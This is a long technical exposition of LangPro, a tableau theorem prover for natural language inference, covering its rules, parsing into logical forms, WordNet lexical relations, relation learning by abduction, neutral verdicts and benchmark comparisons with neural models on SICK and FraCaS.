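The proof starts from the assumption that all three sentences are true (entries 1 to 3). Entry 1 implies that at least one pug is barking. The prover labels this pug c and adds entries 4 and 5. "Several" implies more than one pug, but the proof needs only one.

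The prover then applies entry 2 to c. Either c is not a dog which barks (entry 6) or c is vicious (entry 7). Entry 6 splits again into two cases. If c does not bark, that conflicts with entry 5. If c is not a dog, that conflicts with entry 4, because pugs are dogs.

On the other side, c is vicious. Entry 3 says that no pug is evil, so either c is not a pug or c is not evil. The first option conflicts with entry 4, and the second conflicts with entry 12 because anything vicious is evil. All four branches have closed, so the three sentences cannot be true together.

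LangPro also has a shortcut for this last split. From "no A is B" and "c is an A", it derives "c is not B" directly. Using it on entries 3 and 4 would remove the branch that closes at line 15, leaving three branches.

### Disputing a line

If LangPro lacked the fact pug ⊑ dog, line 11 would disappear and the prover would keep applying rules to the branch above it. Entry 3 would split that branch into one where c is not a pug, which closes at once, and one where c is not evil, which stays open. The open branch describes a barking pug that is neither a dog nor evil. "Every dog which barks is vicious" does not apply to this animal, so all three sentences can be true together.

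The contradiction tableau is now open. The entailment tableau was already open because the premises are compatible with an evil pug. With both open, the verdict changes from contradiction to neutral. The open branch contains `pug : c : T` and `dog : c : F`, from which a reader could work out which fact was missing.

A reader might instead reject vicious ⊑ evil. They might argue that a dog that bites strangers is vicious, but that evil requires an intention that dogs lack. This objection applies only to line 17. The reader can still accept that c is a barking pug, that pugs are dogs, and that c is vicious. Without line 17, the last branch describes a vicious pug that is not evil, and the verdict is again neutral.

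No other pair of entries closes this branch. According to the remaining entries, c is a vicious, barking pug that is not evil, and no stored fact used elsewhere in the proof contradicts this.

Objecting to a rule is more serious. If the rule for a true "every" were wrong, all proofs that used it would be in doubt, whatever their sentences were about.

### Many birds, few birds

The rule for "some" would not help much with "Many birds hover high". It could supply one bird that hovers high, but one bird is not many. For quantifiers such as "many", "few" and "most", LangPro relies on monotonicity. An expression F is upward monotone if

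X ⊑ Y implies F X ⊑ F Y,

and downward monotone if

X ⊑ Y implies F Y ⊑ F X.

"Many birds" is upward monotone because if many birds hover, and hovering is a kind of flying, then many birds fly. "No bird" is downward monotone because if no bird flies, then no bird hovers. A quantifier can have different monotonicity in each of its two arguments. "Every dog barks" entails both "Every pug barks" and "Every dog makes a noise", so "every" is downward monotone in its first argument and upward monotone in its second. LangPro lists these properties for about 20 words, most of them quantifiers.

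The monotonicity rules take two entries at once. When G is upward monotone, the rule for a true and a false entry is:

```
            G A : T
            H B : F
           /        \
   A : d : T        G : B : T
   B : d : F        H : B : F
```

Either A is included in B or it is not. If it is not, something is A but not B, and the left branch introduces a name for it, d, which must be new. If it is, G B is true by upward monotonicity, and the right branch compares G with H. The downward version swaps the two signs on the left branch, so d is B but not A.

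Muskens proves that "No bird moved" entails "No lark flew" by using the downward rule twice. The first use compares the verbs. Its left branch contains something that flew but did not move, and closes because flying is a kind of moving. Its right branch has "no bird" marked true and "no lark" marked false of the same property. The second use compares the nouns. Its left branch contains a lark that is not a bird, so it closes. Its right branch has only the word "no", marked both true and false of the same arguments, so it closes too.

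To test for contradiction, both starting entries have to be true, so LangPro uses a variant of the rule. Abzianidze illustrates it with a proof that "Many birds hover high" contradicts "Few birds fly":

```
 1  many bird (hover high) : T            premise
 2  few bird fly : T                      hypothesis
 │
 ├── 3  hover high : c : T                from 1 and 2
 │   4  fly : c : F                       from 1 and 2
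 │   7  hover : c : T                     from 3
 │      closed                            4 and 7, hover ⊑ fly
 │
 └── 5  many bird : fly : T               from 1 and 2
     6  few bird : fly : T                from 1 and 2
     8  many : [bird, fly] : T            from 5
     9  few : [bird, fly] : T             from 6
        closed                            8 and 9, many | few
```

In the left branch, something hovers high without flying. A rule for modifiers drops "high", and the branch closes because whatever hovers also flies. In the right branch, hovering high is a way of flying, so many birds fly. But in entry 6, few birds fly, and the branch closes because "many" and "few" exclude each other.

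The monotonicity rule separated "hover high" from "bird", so the left branch has no record that c is a bird, and the proof needs hover ⊑ fly to hold for everything. A reader might reject this stored fact because a hovercraft hovers without flying. The objection would be fair, even though the sentences are only about birds and the verdict is right. In the pug proof, by contrast, c is a pug throughout, so the reader can judge vicious ⊑ evil as a claim about dogs.

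### About 80 rules and an order for using them

Textbook tableau systems have a handful of rules, about two for each logical word, but English needs many more. In 2017 LangPro had about 80. About a quarter came from Muskens, and Abzianidze collected the rest by hand while working through problems from SICK and FraCaS. Some rules cover logical words and monotonicity, while others cover particular English constructions, including passives, prepositional phrases, compound nouns, "there is" sentences and verbs such as "know".

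About 25 of the 80 rules are shortcuts, like the one for "no", that each replace several ordinary steps. They make proofs shorter, but the prover could repeat work by applying a shortcut and then the ordinary rule. LangPro avoids this by recording which rules it has applied on each branch and which rules make others redundant.

Several rules can often apply at the same time, and the proof engine chooses between them by asking four questions in order:

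1. Does the rule preserve all the information in the original entry, so that the prover can then ignore that entry?
2. Does it avoid splitting the branch?
3. Does it avoid introducing a new individual?
4. Does it avoid having to pick an individual already on the branch?

The engine prefers a rule with a "yes" to the first question, then uses the second question to break ties, and so on. For the rules in the pug proof, the answers are:

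| Rule | Keeps all information | No split | No new individual | No old individual to pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True "some" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| False conjunction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| True "every", true "no" | No | No | Yes | No |

This explains the order of the pug proof. At the start, the rules for "every" and "no" have no individual to apply to, so the prover begins with "several". It uses "every" next, and on the branch where c is vicious, it removes "be" before applying the rule for "no". The rules for "every" and "no" come last because each application covers only one individual, so the prover has to keep the original sentence in case another individual appears.

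The order matters because the prover cannot search forever, and some searches never end. Muskens warns that complete rules for "every" and "some" make the system undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle every problem. Abzianidze gives the example of testing whether "Everyone loves someone" entails "Everyone loves themselves". A counterexample must include a person c who does not love c. By the premise, c loves someone, whom the prover calls d. Then d must love someone too, and so on without end. Two people who love each other but not themselves would be a counterexample, but these rules introduce a new person each time and never reach it.

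LangPro stops after a fixed number of rule applications, 400 by default. The exact limit makes little difference on SICK. When Abzianidze allowed 1,600 applications on the training portion, 97.4% of the proofs found needed no more than 50.

The order has a larger effect. On the same portion, with a limit of 200, Abzianidze compared two criteria, one giving priority to rules that introduce no new individuals and the other to rules that keep all the information. Switching to the second raised recall from 48.1% to 51.7% and left precision almost unchanged. Both runs used the same rules and word facts, so the search order alone caused some of the neutral verdicts in the first run.

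### What sound rules guarantee

A rule is sound if every possible situation that fits all the entries on a branch also fits at least one of the branches that the rule produces from it.

The rule for a true "every" passes this test. In any situation where every A is B, an individual c either is not an A, which fits the left branch, or is an A and therefore also a B, which fits the right branch. The rule for a true "some" passes because any situation where some A is B contains an individual that is both, and the new name c can refer to it.

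If all the rules are sound, and the closure rules close only impossible branches, a closed tableau proves that no situation fits the starting entries. If a situation did fit them, it would still fit at least one branch after each rule application. But every branch of a closed tableau is closed, and no situation fits a closed branch.

Muskens does not prove soundness for the system as a whole, but a reader can check its rules for logical words and monotonicity one by one, as with "every" and "some". The monotonicity rules are sound as long as the words really have the properties assigned to them.

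Those properties can be disputed. FraCaS labels "Few female committee members are from southern Europe" as following from "Few committee members are from southern Europe", and Abzianidze got LangPro to prove this by treating "few" as downward monotone in its first argument. This is correct if "few" means a small number, but the inference can fail if it means a small proportion. If the only southern Europeans on a committee of 100 are its three female members, the premise is true because three out of 100 is a small proportion, but the conclusion is false because all the women are from southern Europe.

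The facts used to close branches need the same scrutiny. In another proof, Abzianidze shows that "Every prover halts quickly" entails "Most tableau provers terminate". Monotonicity reduces this to three comparisons: halting is terminating, tableau provers are provers, and "every" entails "most" (every ⊑ most). The last comparison fails if there are no tableau provers. "Every tableau prover terminates" would then be true in standard logic, since there is no exception, but "Most tableau provers terminate" would be false, since the usual definition of "most" requires more of them to terminate than not. Most people would assume there are some tableau provers and accept the inference.

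Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a verdict based on an open tableau is correct. That would require completeness, which means the rules can prove every relation that holds, but Muskens aimed for natural rules instead. LangPro can fail to prove a valid inference because it lacks a rule for some construction in it. Abzianidze attributes roughly a quarter of LangPro's wrong neutral verdicts on SICK to missing rules.

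### Rules written to fit English

Many of the rules for English constructions are based on someone's judgement about how a construction behaves. They cannot be derived from a definition of "every" or of monotonicity, and no theorem guarantees that they are correct.

To prove from "A group of scouts are hiking through the grass" that people are walking, LangPro has to infer that the scouts are hiking because the group is. Abzianidze wrote a rule for this under which, roughly, whatever is true of a group is true of its members. This is right for hiking, but a group can be large without any of its members being large.

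Another rule deals with phrases such as "do a dance", where the noun carries most of the meaning. It closes a branch on which someone does a dance but does not dance. Abzianidze states the rule for six verbs: "do", "get", "give", "have", "make" and "take". With "get", it would also close a branch on which someone got a call but did not call, even though the person who gets a call is not the one who makes it.

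Some rules compensate for parser errors. "A boy saw a criminal with a telescope" can mean that the boy used the telescope or that the criminal had it, and parsers often choose the wrong reading. One of LangPro's closure rules largely ignores the difference. It closes a branch on which the boy saw the criminal and the criminal had the telescope, but the boy did not use the telescope to see the criminal. Strictly, this is a mistake, since the boy might have seen the criminal with the naked eye.

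The rule is still useful because the parser can analyse the same phrase differently in the premise and the hypothesis. For example, it attached "in a pot" to "mixing" in the premise "There is no man mixing vegetables in a pot", but to "vegetables" in the hypothesis "A man is mixing vegetables in a pot". The rule treats the two analyses as equivalent, and Abzianidze reports that LangPro correctly proves the contradiction.

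Users can also relax the rules through settings. One setting lets LangPro infer from "c is a baby kangaroo" that c is a baby and c is a kangaroo, which Abzianidze says it does "for better or worse". By the same reasoning, LangPro would infer that a toy gun is a gun, unless someone had listed "toy" as an exception.

The tableau labels each of these steps with its rule's name, so a reader can challenge them as easily as the step from vicious to evil. But the reader has to know what the rule allows, and it is hard to tell from a label such as "PP@V" that the rule is designed to merge two readings of a sentence.

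The case for trusting the linguistic rules is therefore empirical. Abzianidze developed many of them by running the prover on 500 SICK problems. When a verdict was wrong, Abzianidze looked first for a mistake in the LLFs, then a missing rule, then a missing word fact. Abzianidze tried to avoid additions that were unsound or worked for only one problem.

Abzianidze then ran LangPro on the 4,500 training problems and examined the neutral pairs for which it had found a proof. Almost all of these errors came from the parsers or from WordNet, the dictionary that supplies most of the word facts. This is good evidence that the rules rarely cause errors on sentences like those in SICK, which average about nine words. The rules could cause more errors on longer or more varied text, which could contain many more cases like the groups that are large and the people who get calls.

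## What decides the verdict outside the proof

The parsers and WordNet cause most of LangPro's false proofs. Both are separate from the tableau rules, so a reader who checks only the rules will miss their mistakes. Abzianidze chose LangPro's proofs as a source of explanations partly because their structure is faithful to the tableau method. The proofs show how the prover got from the logical forms to the verdict, but not how the program got from the sentences to the logical forms. Premise 4 of the argument for proofs, that the logical forms mean what the sentences mean, depends on those earlier steps.

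### From a sentence to a logical form

Abzianidze illustrates the process with a SICK sentence, "Nobody is rinsing a steak with water". It has four steps.

First, a parser works out the sentence's grammatical structure. LangPro uses parsers for Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), which gives each word a category showing what it combines with and on which side. "Walks", for example, has the category S\NP, which means it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. Most words can have several categories, and a sentence can have many possible structures. The parser picks a structure using statistics learned from a large collection of parsed sentences.

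The second step removes the distinction between left and right, so the categories S\NP and S/NP both become a function from noun phrases to sentences. This preserves the meaning because the structure already records who is rinsing what.

In the third step, 13 correction rules repair parts of the structure that make no sense as logic. The parser relabels the noun "water" as a noun phrase without giving the change a meaning, so a rule inserts "a", which here means only that there is some water. Another rule replaces "nobody" with "no person". Others turn fixed expressions such as "in front of" into single units. Abzianidze wrote the rules by hand while studying about 1,700 parsed sentences from FraCaS and SICK.

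The fourth step moves phrases such as "no person" and "a steak" to the front, where the tableau rules can apply to them. In simplified form, the steps after parsing produce:

```
Step 2   be (rinse (a steak) (with water)) nobody
Step 3   be (rinse (a steak) (with (a water))) (no person)
Step 4   no person (be (λz. a steak (λx. a water (λy. rinse x (with y) z))))
```

Each λ marks the place that the phrase before it fills in the sentence. Here z is the person, x is the steak and y is the water.

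The phrases could also go to the front in a different order, so the program generates several LLFs. One of the alternatives is:

```
a water (λy. a steak (λx. no person (be (rinse x (with y)))))
```

This means there is some water and some steak such that nobody is rinsing that steak with that water. Someone could still be rinsing another steak. If the hypothesis were "Someone is rinsing a steak with water", the first LLF would give a contradiction and the second would give neutral. LangPro normally uses only the first LLF on the list, which usually follows the order of the phrases in the sentence and here gives the natural reading.

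A person can inspect steps 2 to 4 because they consist of fixed rules, but the parser attaches "with water" to "rinsing" and not to "steak" because of numbers it learned from data. *A Logic-Based Framework for Natural Language Inference in Dutch* (Abzianidze and Kogkalidis, 2021) uses a neural network as one of its two parsers. The prover's verdicts then depend partly on the kind of calculation that proofs were supposed to replace. A reader can still judge the parser's output, because it is a claim about the structure of a sentence.

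### A valid proof about the wrong sentence

LangPro proves that the premise "There is no man and child kayaking through gentle waters" contradicts the hypothesis "A man and a young boy are riding in a yellow kayak", but the gold label is neutral. Abzianidze (2020), in *Solving Textual Entailment with the Theorem Prover for Natural Language*, traces the error to the parsers, which both applied "no" to "man" alone. This makes the premise mean that there is no man and that there is a child kayaking. The hypothesis entails that there is a man, so it contradicts this reading of the premise.

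Every step of such a proof can be correct even though its first line is wrong. The hypothesis introduces a man, the premise rules out any man, and the branch closes, but the brackets in the first line group "no" with "man" and leave out "child". A reader who understands the brackets could find the mistake by comparing that line with the original sentence, but would need a reason to look.

Some errors are harder to see. LangPro also finds a contradiction between "A man with no hat is sitting on the ground" and "A man with a backwards hat is sitting on the ground". Two different men could easily make both sentences true. In simplified form, the LLF of the first sentence is:

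```
no hat (λy. a (with y man) (λx. sit-on-the-ground x))
```

This means that no man with a hat is sitting on the ground. The words are right, and only the position of "no hat" is wrong. Abzianidze attributes the error to LangPro's system of grammatical types, which does not let "no hat" stay inside the phrase about the man. The error occurs with both parsers, so comparing their results would not reveal it.

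An inaccurate LLF can also lead to the right verdict. In another SICK problem, a girl "is chasing the base runner with a number on the jersey", and the hypothesis replaces "base runner" with "player". The EasyCCG parser attached "with a number" to "chasing" in both sentences, as if the girl were using the number to chase someone. Because the mistake was the same in both, the phrases still matched, and LangPro found a proof in 8 rule applications. The C&C parser was more accurate, analysing the phrase correctly in one of the two sentences, but the resulting mismatch meant that the proof took 20 applications and needed a special rule that ignores the difference.

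Abzianidze reports that parser mistakes very rarely produce false proofs, and that word senses or questionable gold labels explain about 80% of the false proofs on SICK. The Dutch results are similar. Abzianidze and Kogkalidis examined 33 neutral problems for which every version of their prover had found a proof. They attributed 21 to inaccurate word relations and 11 to debatable labels. But this sample probably understates the parsers' role, because the versions used two different parsers, and a mistake in only one of them would usually not have led every version to a proof.

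More often, a bad parse prevents a proof. In Abzianidze's example, "There is no girl in white dancing", the parser took "white dancing" to be a noun phrase, so LangPro failed to find the contradiction with "A girl in white is dancing". If a language model replaced the parser, its logical forms would still need checking, and work such as *FOL-Proof* (2026) is about verifying language models' translations into logic.

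### All the senses of a word

WordNet is a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. It links these sets by relations such as "more general than" and "opposite of". LangPro accepts A ⊑ B if any sense of A is the same as, or more specific than, any sense of B. It does not determine which sense a sentence uses.

This approach helps LangPro find relations it would otherwise miss, and it is hard to improve on because even human annotators agree only 72.5% of the time when choosing between WordNet's fine-grained senses. But it also lets LangPro prove that a person folding a sheet is folding a piece of paper, even though the sheet could be for a bed, and that if a boy is playing the piano, a man is playing it.

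The prover can use two senses of one word at once. In Abzianidze's example, "The child is crying" entails "The child is screaming and weeping". One sense of "cry" is to utter a sudden loud cry, which WordNet groups with "scream", and another is to weep. The proof needs both, but a speaker would normally mean only one. LangPro does not infer that a screaming child is weeping, because WordNet relates no sense of "scream" to any sense of "weep".

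The closing step of a printed proof shows the rule and the two entries that clash, but not the senses that WordNet matched. A reader thinking of stationery might accept that a sheet is paper, while one thinking of laundry would reject it. They would be judging different claims, and neither could tell from the proof which one LangPro had used. This weakens premise 3, that a person can judge each lexical relation on its own. Users can reduce the problem by limiting LangPro to the most frequent senses of each word, but this may lose some correct proofs.

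Sometimes the database is wrong. The Dutch prover used kat ⊑ hond, which means that every cat is a dog, and this contributed to six false proofs. Open Dutch WordNet correctly listed dogs as a kind of pet, but it also listed pets as a kind of dog. Since cats are pets, the prover concluded that cats are dogs. Anyone who reads the closing step can see that the relation is false, but to fix it they would have to find the incorrect link between pets and dogs in the database.

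### Learning word facts by running the prover backwards

No dictionary contains every relation between words that a prover needs. Abzianidze (2020), in *Learning as Abduction*, added a way to learn more of them from NLI problems with gold labels. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. Here the observation is the gold label, and the explanation is a set of relations that would let LangPro prove it.

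In Abzianidze's example, the premise is that a boy cradles a hedgehog, and the hypothesis is that a young person holds a small animal. The gold label is entailment. LangPro knows that boys are people, that hedgehogs are animals and that cradling is a way of holding. It names the boy b and the hedgehog h, and marks the hypothesis as false. The main entries are:

```
boy : b : T
hedgehog : h : T
cradle : [h, b] : T
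 │
 ├── young person : b : F      open
 ├── small animal : h : F      open
 └── hold : [h, b] : F         closed, cradle ⊑ hold
```

Two branches remain open because LangPro doesn't know that boys are young or that hedgehogs are small.

A closure rule normally uses two entries and a stored fact to close a branch. The learning program runs the rule in reverse: given the two entries and the assumption that the branch should close, it works out which fact would close it. Either boy ⊑ young person or boy ⊑ young would close the first branch, the latter because LangPro already has the fact that b is a person. Either hedgehog ⊑ small animal or hedgehog ⊑ small would close the second.

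Each branch can therefore close in three ways: with the first fact, the second, or both. This gives nine possible explanations for the whole tableau. Abzianidze uses several filters to choose among them:

- The expressions in a relation can have at most three words and must belong to the same broad word class. This excludes boy ⊑ young, which relates a noun to an adjective.
- The set must contain no unnecessary facts.
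- The facts must not conflict with stored facts or with the sentences in the problem. A sentence about baby pandas, for example, rules out the claim that nothing is both a baby and a panda.
- Adding the facts must increase the number of training problems that LangPro gets right.

If several sets remain, the program picks the one that improves training accuracy most, and breaks ties by picking the one with the fewest words. In the hedgehog example, the restriction on word classes leaves boy ⊑ young person and hedgehog ⊑ small animal.

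The program Abzianidze built would not learn these two facts from this problem. Searching all combinations would take too long, so it searches only for sets of facts that can close every open branch by themselves. No such set exists here, because the two branches need different facts. If the hypothesis were "A person holds a small animal", only the second branch would be open, and the program could learn that hedgehogs are small animals.

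From 5,000 SICK problems, the program learned 312 relations. Abzianidze judged each of them outside the context of the original sentences:

| Judgement | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Correct | 26.6% | Lying down excludes running around |
| Wrong | 28.8% | star ⊑ sky |
| Reversed | 28.9% | look ⊑ stare |
| Dependent on context | 15.7% | in ⊑ at |

The reversed relations would be correct in the opposite direction, since staring is a way of looking. The relation *in ⊑ at* came from a problem about "in the dark" and "at night". Relating the two whole phrases would have been more reasonable, but the program chooses shorter relations over longer ones.

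Mistakes in the gold labels caused other errors. In SICK, the pair "A monkey is brushing the dog" and "The monkey is not brushing a bull dog" is labeled a contradiction. This is correct only if the dog must be a bulldog, so the program learned dog ⊑ bull dog. The Dutch version learned the same false relation from its translation of SICK. In the Dutch study, Abzianidze and Kogkalidis judged 32.9% of 161 learned relations correct, a slightly higher share than in English.

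More than half of the English relations are wrong or reversed, yet LangPro's precision on the SICK test problems stayed above 94%. One likely reason is that the last filter rewards agreement with the gold labels, whether or not a relation is true. Many false relations also cause errors only when a particular pair of words appears in the right places. High precision therefore does not show that the facts in the proofs are true.

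If LangPro uses dog ⊑ bull dog to prove that a running dog is a running bulldog, a reader will see the problem immediately. The bad relation can go unnoticed until a proof uses it, but a maintainer could find it earlier by reading through the list, which has only 312 relations. Reading the list would be much harder for a comparable system that, according to Abzianidze, extracted 9,445 axioms from the same data. Some relations depend on context, however, and a person can judge those only when they appear in a proof.

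### Settings that change the verdict

The same sentences and word facts can lead to different verdicts under different settings. The simplest example is the limit on rule applications, which has only a small effect on SICK. In a test with learned relations, reducing the limit from 800 to 50 lowered average accuracy from 82.90% to 82.64% and cut computing time by almost 90%.

The setting that splits "baby kangaroo" into "baby" and "kangaroo" can also change a verdict. It would treat a small elephant as something that is small and is an elephant. Since elephants are animals, the prover could then conclude that a small elephant is a small animal.

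A third setting controls whether LangPro assumes that a phrase with "the" refers to something that exists, which logicians call existential import. Without this assumption, "The dog is barking" could be false because the dog is silent or because there is no dog. With it, only the first is possible. Suppose the premise is "There is no dog" and the hypothesis is "The dog is barking". With existential import, the hypothesis requires a dog whether it is true or false, so both tableaux would close and the verdict would be neutral. Without it, only the contradiction tableau would close, and the verdict would be contradiction. Both tableaux can therefore close even when the premises are consistent.

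LangPro can also align the sentences before the proof by treating a phrase they share as a single unit. This shortens proofs, but it can affect what the sentences are about. For example, "A woman is not talking on a telephone" and "A woman is talking on a telephone" might describe different women. A strong form of alignment replaces "a woman" with the same name in both sentences, and LangPro then proves a contradiction in three rule applications. Abzianidze reports that this form raised accuracy on SICK by 2%, compared with 1% for a weaker form that does not align phrases like "a woman". The assumption that both sentences describe the same woman is built into the starting entries, and no later step states it.

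Finally, users can combine parsers. LangPro runs separately on each parser's output and accepts a proof from any of them. Without learned relations, it found 62.2% of the entailments and contradictions in the SICK test set using C&C, EasyCCG and a third parser, DepCCG, compared with 57.7% to 59.2% using each parser alone. In the 2015 version, which combined two parsers, the verdict was neutral if one led to a proof of entailment and the other to a proof of contradiction.

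Combining parsers can also let a mistake through. According to FraCaS, "Most Europeans who are resident in Europe can travel freely within Europe" does not entail "Most Europeans can travel freely within Europe." LangPro correctly answered neutral with C&C. With EasyCCG, it treated "who are resident in Europe" as an aside about all Europeans and proved an entailment. A combined prover that accepts a proof from either parser would return the wrong verdict. Readers would have good reason to check the logical form if they knew that the parsers had led to different results, but the proof alone would not show this.

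### What lies behind a neutral verdict

LangPro returns neutral far more often than it finds a proof. In one 2015 evaluation by Abzianidze, covering all 4,927 SICK test problems, it found 1,336 proofs and returned neutral without a proof for the other 3,591 problems, almost three quarters of the total. About 2.5% of the proofs led to the wrong label, compared with 23% of the neutral verdicts.

The project's own documentation for LangPro explains entailment as "yes", contradiction as "no" and neutral as "unknown". "Unknown" is the better description, because a neutral verdict can have very different causes:

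| Cause | Tableaux | Rules left to apply? | Is the situation on the open branch possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real counterexample | Both open | No | Yes |
| Missing relation | Both open | No | No |
| Exhausted limit | Both open | Yes | Not yet known |
| Inconsistent premises | Both closed | No | There is no open branch |

Only a real counterexample shows that neutral is the right answer. In one SICK problem, the premise is "A man is pushing the buttons of a microwave", and the hypothesis is that a man is being pushed toward the buttons. LangPro's answer of neutral is correct because the premise can be true whether or not the hypothesis is.

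When the prover lacks a relation it needs, a tableau that should close stays open. In one Dutch problem, it lacked the fact that someone who plays football is playing with a ball, so a branch describing someone who plays football but not with a ball stayed open. A missing rule can have the same effect. LangPro failed to infer that a man emptying "a container made of plastic" is emptying "a plastic container" because it had no rule relating the two constructions.

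Missing knowledge of this kind explained about half of the wrong neutral verdicts in a sample of 200 English problems. For Dutch, Abzianidze and Kogkalidis found 1,038 entailments and contradictions that no version of the prover had proved, and examined 60 of them. They attributed 17 of these failures to missing world knowledge, 17 to missing or faulty rules, 15 to missing word relations, 7 to questionable labels and 4 to bad parses.

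If the prover reaches its limit, it treats any unclosed branch as open, even though the next step might have closed it, so more computing time could change the verdict. The limit probably explains few neutral verdicts on SICK, where most proofs are short, but longer sentences and larger sets of premises would give the prover more to work through.

When the premises are inconsistent, the tableaux for entailment and contradiction both close, so there is no counterexample to inspect. LangPro also returns neutral if it finds that a single sentence contradicts itself, so it can miss an obvious answer. "Nobody is cooking okra in a pan" contradicts "Someone is cooking okra in a pan", but LangPro returned neutral for the pair because a parsing error equated "someone" with "okra", which made a sentence appear to contradict itself.

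The Dutch prover returns neutral without building a tableau if the parser fails to produce a usable structure for either sentence. One of its parsers covered 94.1% of the problems and the other 97.7%, so a version with only one parser could have returned several hundred neutral verdicts without attempting a proof.

A bare "neutral" label hides all these differences. LangPro could report that it had no parse, reached its limit or closed both tableaux, since it can detect each of these events. It cannot automatically distinguish a real counterexample from a missing relation, because in both cases it has applied all its rules and found no clash.

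### When an open branch can serve as an explanation

In propositional logic, a finished open branch always describes a counterexample, such as the dog in the garden. An open branch in LangPro may not describe one, because the prover lacks many rules and word facts. The branch can explain why the prover did not find a proof if the reader knows whether the search finished, but it can explain why a hypothesis does not follow only if the logical forms are accurate and the situation on the branch is possible. To justify a neutral verdict, a reader needs two such branches, one from the entailment tableau, in which the hypothesis is false, and one from the contradiction tableau, in which it is true.

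For the microwave problem, the first branch could describe a man pushing the buttons while nobody is being pushed toward them. The second could describe a man pushing the buttons while another man is being pushed toward them. Both situations are easy to imagine, so the neutral verdict is justified. A branch about someone playing football without a ball would instead suggest that a fact is missing.

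To check a closed tableau, the reader can look for a false fact among those the prover used, but to check an open one, the reader has to think of a true fact that the prover did not use. The relevant entries may also be hard to find, since LangPro's actual tree has 53 entries on 8 branches even for the simpler version of the hedgehog problem, with no "young" or "small". User studies of missing entailments can test whether people find the missing fact in practice.

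Even when a branch is short and accurate, readers can agree about what the prover did and still disagree about the right label. The hedgehog tableau has an open branch with a hedgehog that is not a small animal. A logician could accept this as a counterexample, since nothing in the premise rules out a large hedgehog. An ordinary reader might reply that hedgehogs are small, so the answer should be entailment.

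## Precision and coverage compared with neural models

In SICK, a vote among crowd workers settles disputed labels. The best provers were within a few points of neural models in accuracy until about 2020, but have since fallen further behind. Even with the same accuracy, a prover and a neural model make different mistakes, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular verdict.

### Scores on SICK

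*Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2018) presents one of LangPro's two main rivals among systems that build proofs. It uses natural deduction, which takes the hypothesis as a goal and works out what the premise has to supply to reach it. In the paper's example, the premise is "A lady is cutting up some meat precisely" and the hypothesis is "Some meat is being cut into pieces by a woman". The system translates both into formulas about a cutting event with a subject and an object. It matches the people, the meat and the cutting, which leaves only "into pieces" unproved. If the gold label of a training pair calls for a proof, the system turns whatever is left over into a new axiom, in this case that cutting something up precisely means cutting it into pieces.

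*MonaLog* describes a simpler system that rewrites the premise. The system marks each word with an arrow to show whether a more general or a more specific expression can replace it, then generates new sentences and checks whether the hypothesis is among them. From "Every linguist swims" it can generate "Every semanticist swims", "Every linguist moves" and "Most linguists swim". The proof is a short series of ordinary sentences, so it is easier to read than a tableau. But the system makes at most two replacements by default and handles changes in sentence structure poorly, so a preliminary step has to turn passive sentences into active ones.

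The table compares these systems with BERT and RoBERTa, two neural models pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further on SICK. The LangPro scores come from Abzianidze, the RoBERTa score from Kalouli and colleagues, and both BERT scores from *MonaLog*.

| System | Year | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LangPro, three parsers | 2020 | 97.6 | 62.2 | 83.0 |
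| LangPro, with learned relations | 2020 | 94.3 | 67.9 | 84.4 |
| Natural deduction, no added axioms | 2018 | 98.9 | 46.5 | 76.7 |
| Natural deduction, word axioms | 2018 | 97.1 | 63.6 | 83.1 |
| Natural deduction, word and phrase axioms | 2018 | 84.2 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| MonaLog | 2019 | 83.8 | 70.7 | 77.2 |
| MonaLog, with BERT added | 2019 | – | – | 85.4 |
| BERT alone | 2019 | – | – | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa alone | 2023 | – | – | 90.5 |

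MonaLog's precision and recall are averages over all three labels, including neutral, so they are not comparable with the others. Recalculating them from its scores for each label gives a precision of about 89% and a recall of about 55% on the measures used for LangPro. The combined system, which uses MonaLog's verdict when there is a proof and BERT's otherwise, did slightly worse than BERT alone.

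According to Abzianidze, human performance on SICK averages around 84%. LangPro and the natural-deduction system reach this level. RoBERTa exceeds it, so it predicts the crowd's vote better than a typical person does.

In 2017, Abzianidze reported that LangPro reached 87% accuracy on the sections of FraCaS that researchers commonly use for evaluation. Some of LangPro's rules came from working through FraCaS problems, so this figure does not measure accuracy on unseen data. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) treats diagnostic sets such as FraCaS as a way to find out where a model struggles, not as a test of overall performance.

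These scores are now mostly of historical interest, although SICK and FraCaS are both still in use. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) report 83% on SICK for SLITE, a deliberately simple model that combines 17 measurements of a sentence pair. *COLE* (2025), a French benchmark for language models, includes a version of FraCaS. But researchers tend to test large language models on newer or more specialised sets, so these models are hard to compare directly with LangPro.

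### How much of the test set has a proof

About 43% of the 4,927 test problems are entailments or contradictions. Multiplying this share by recall gives the share of problems with a correct proof, and dividing the result by precision gives the share with any proof:

coverage = (share of entailments and contradictions × recall) / precision

For LangPro with three parsers, this is 0.433 × 0.622 / 0.976, or about 28%. With learned relations it is about 31%. The same calculation gives approximate numbers of proofs:

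| System | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural deduction, no added axioms | 990 | 10 | 20% |
| LangPro, three parsers | 1,330 | 30 | 28% |
| LangPro, with learned relations | 1,450 | 90 | 31% |
| Natural deduction, word and phrase axioms | 1,650 | 310 | 40% |

LangPro with three parsers gets 83% of the problems right but finds a proof for only 28% of all problems. Its proofs contribute 27 percentage points of the accuracy. The other 56 points come from neutral pairs for which it finds no proof, and it would get those right without any rules or word facts.

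High precision can be just as misleading when coverage is low. A program that proved an entailment only when the two sentences were identical would have perfect precision but be almost useless. In the table, the natural-deduction system without added axioms makes the fewest mistakes in what it proves, but it proves the least and has the lowest accuracy of the four.

The learned relations gave LangPro about 120 more correct proofs and 55 more wrong ones, which Abzianidze reports as a net gain of 67 problems. This helps someone who wants as many correct labels as possible, but hurts someone who relies on the proofs, because nearly 6% of them now lead to the wrong label, up from 2.4%. The natural-deduction system with all its axioms has almost the same accuracy as LangPro, but 16% of its proofs lead to the wrong label.

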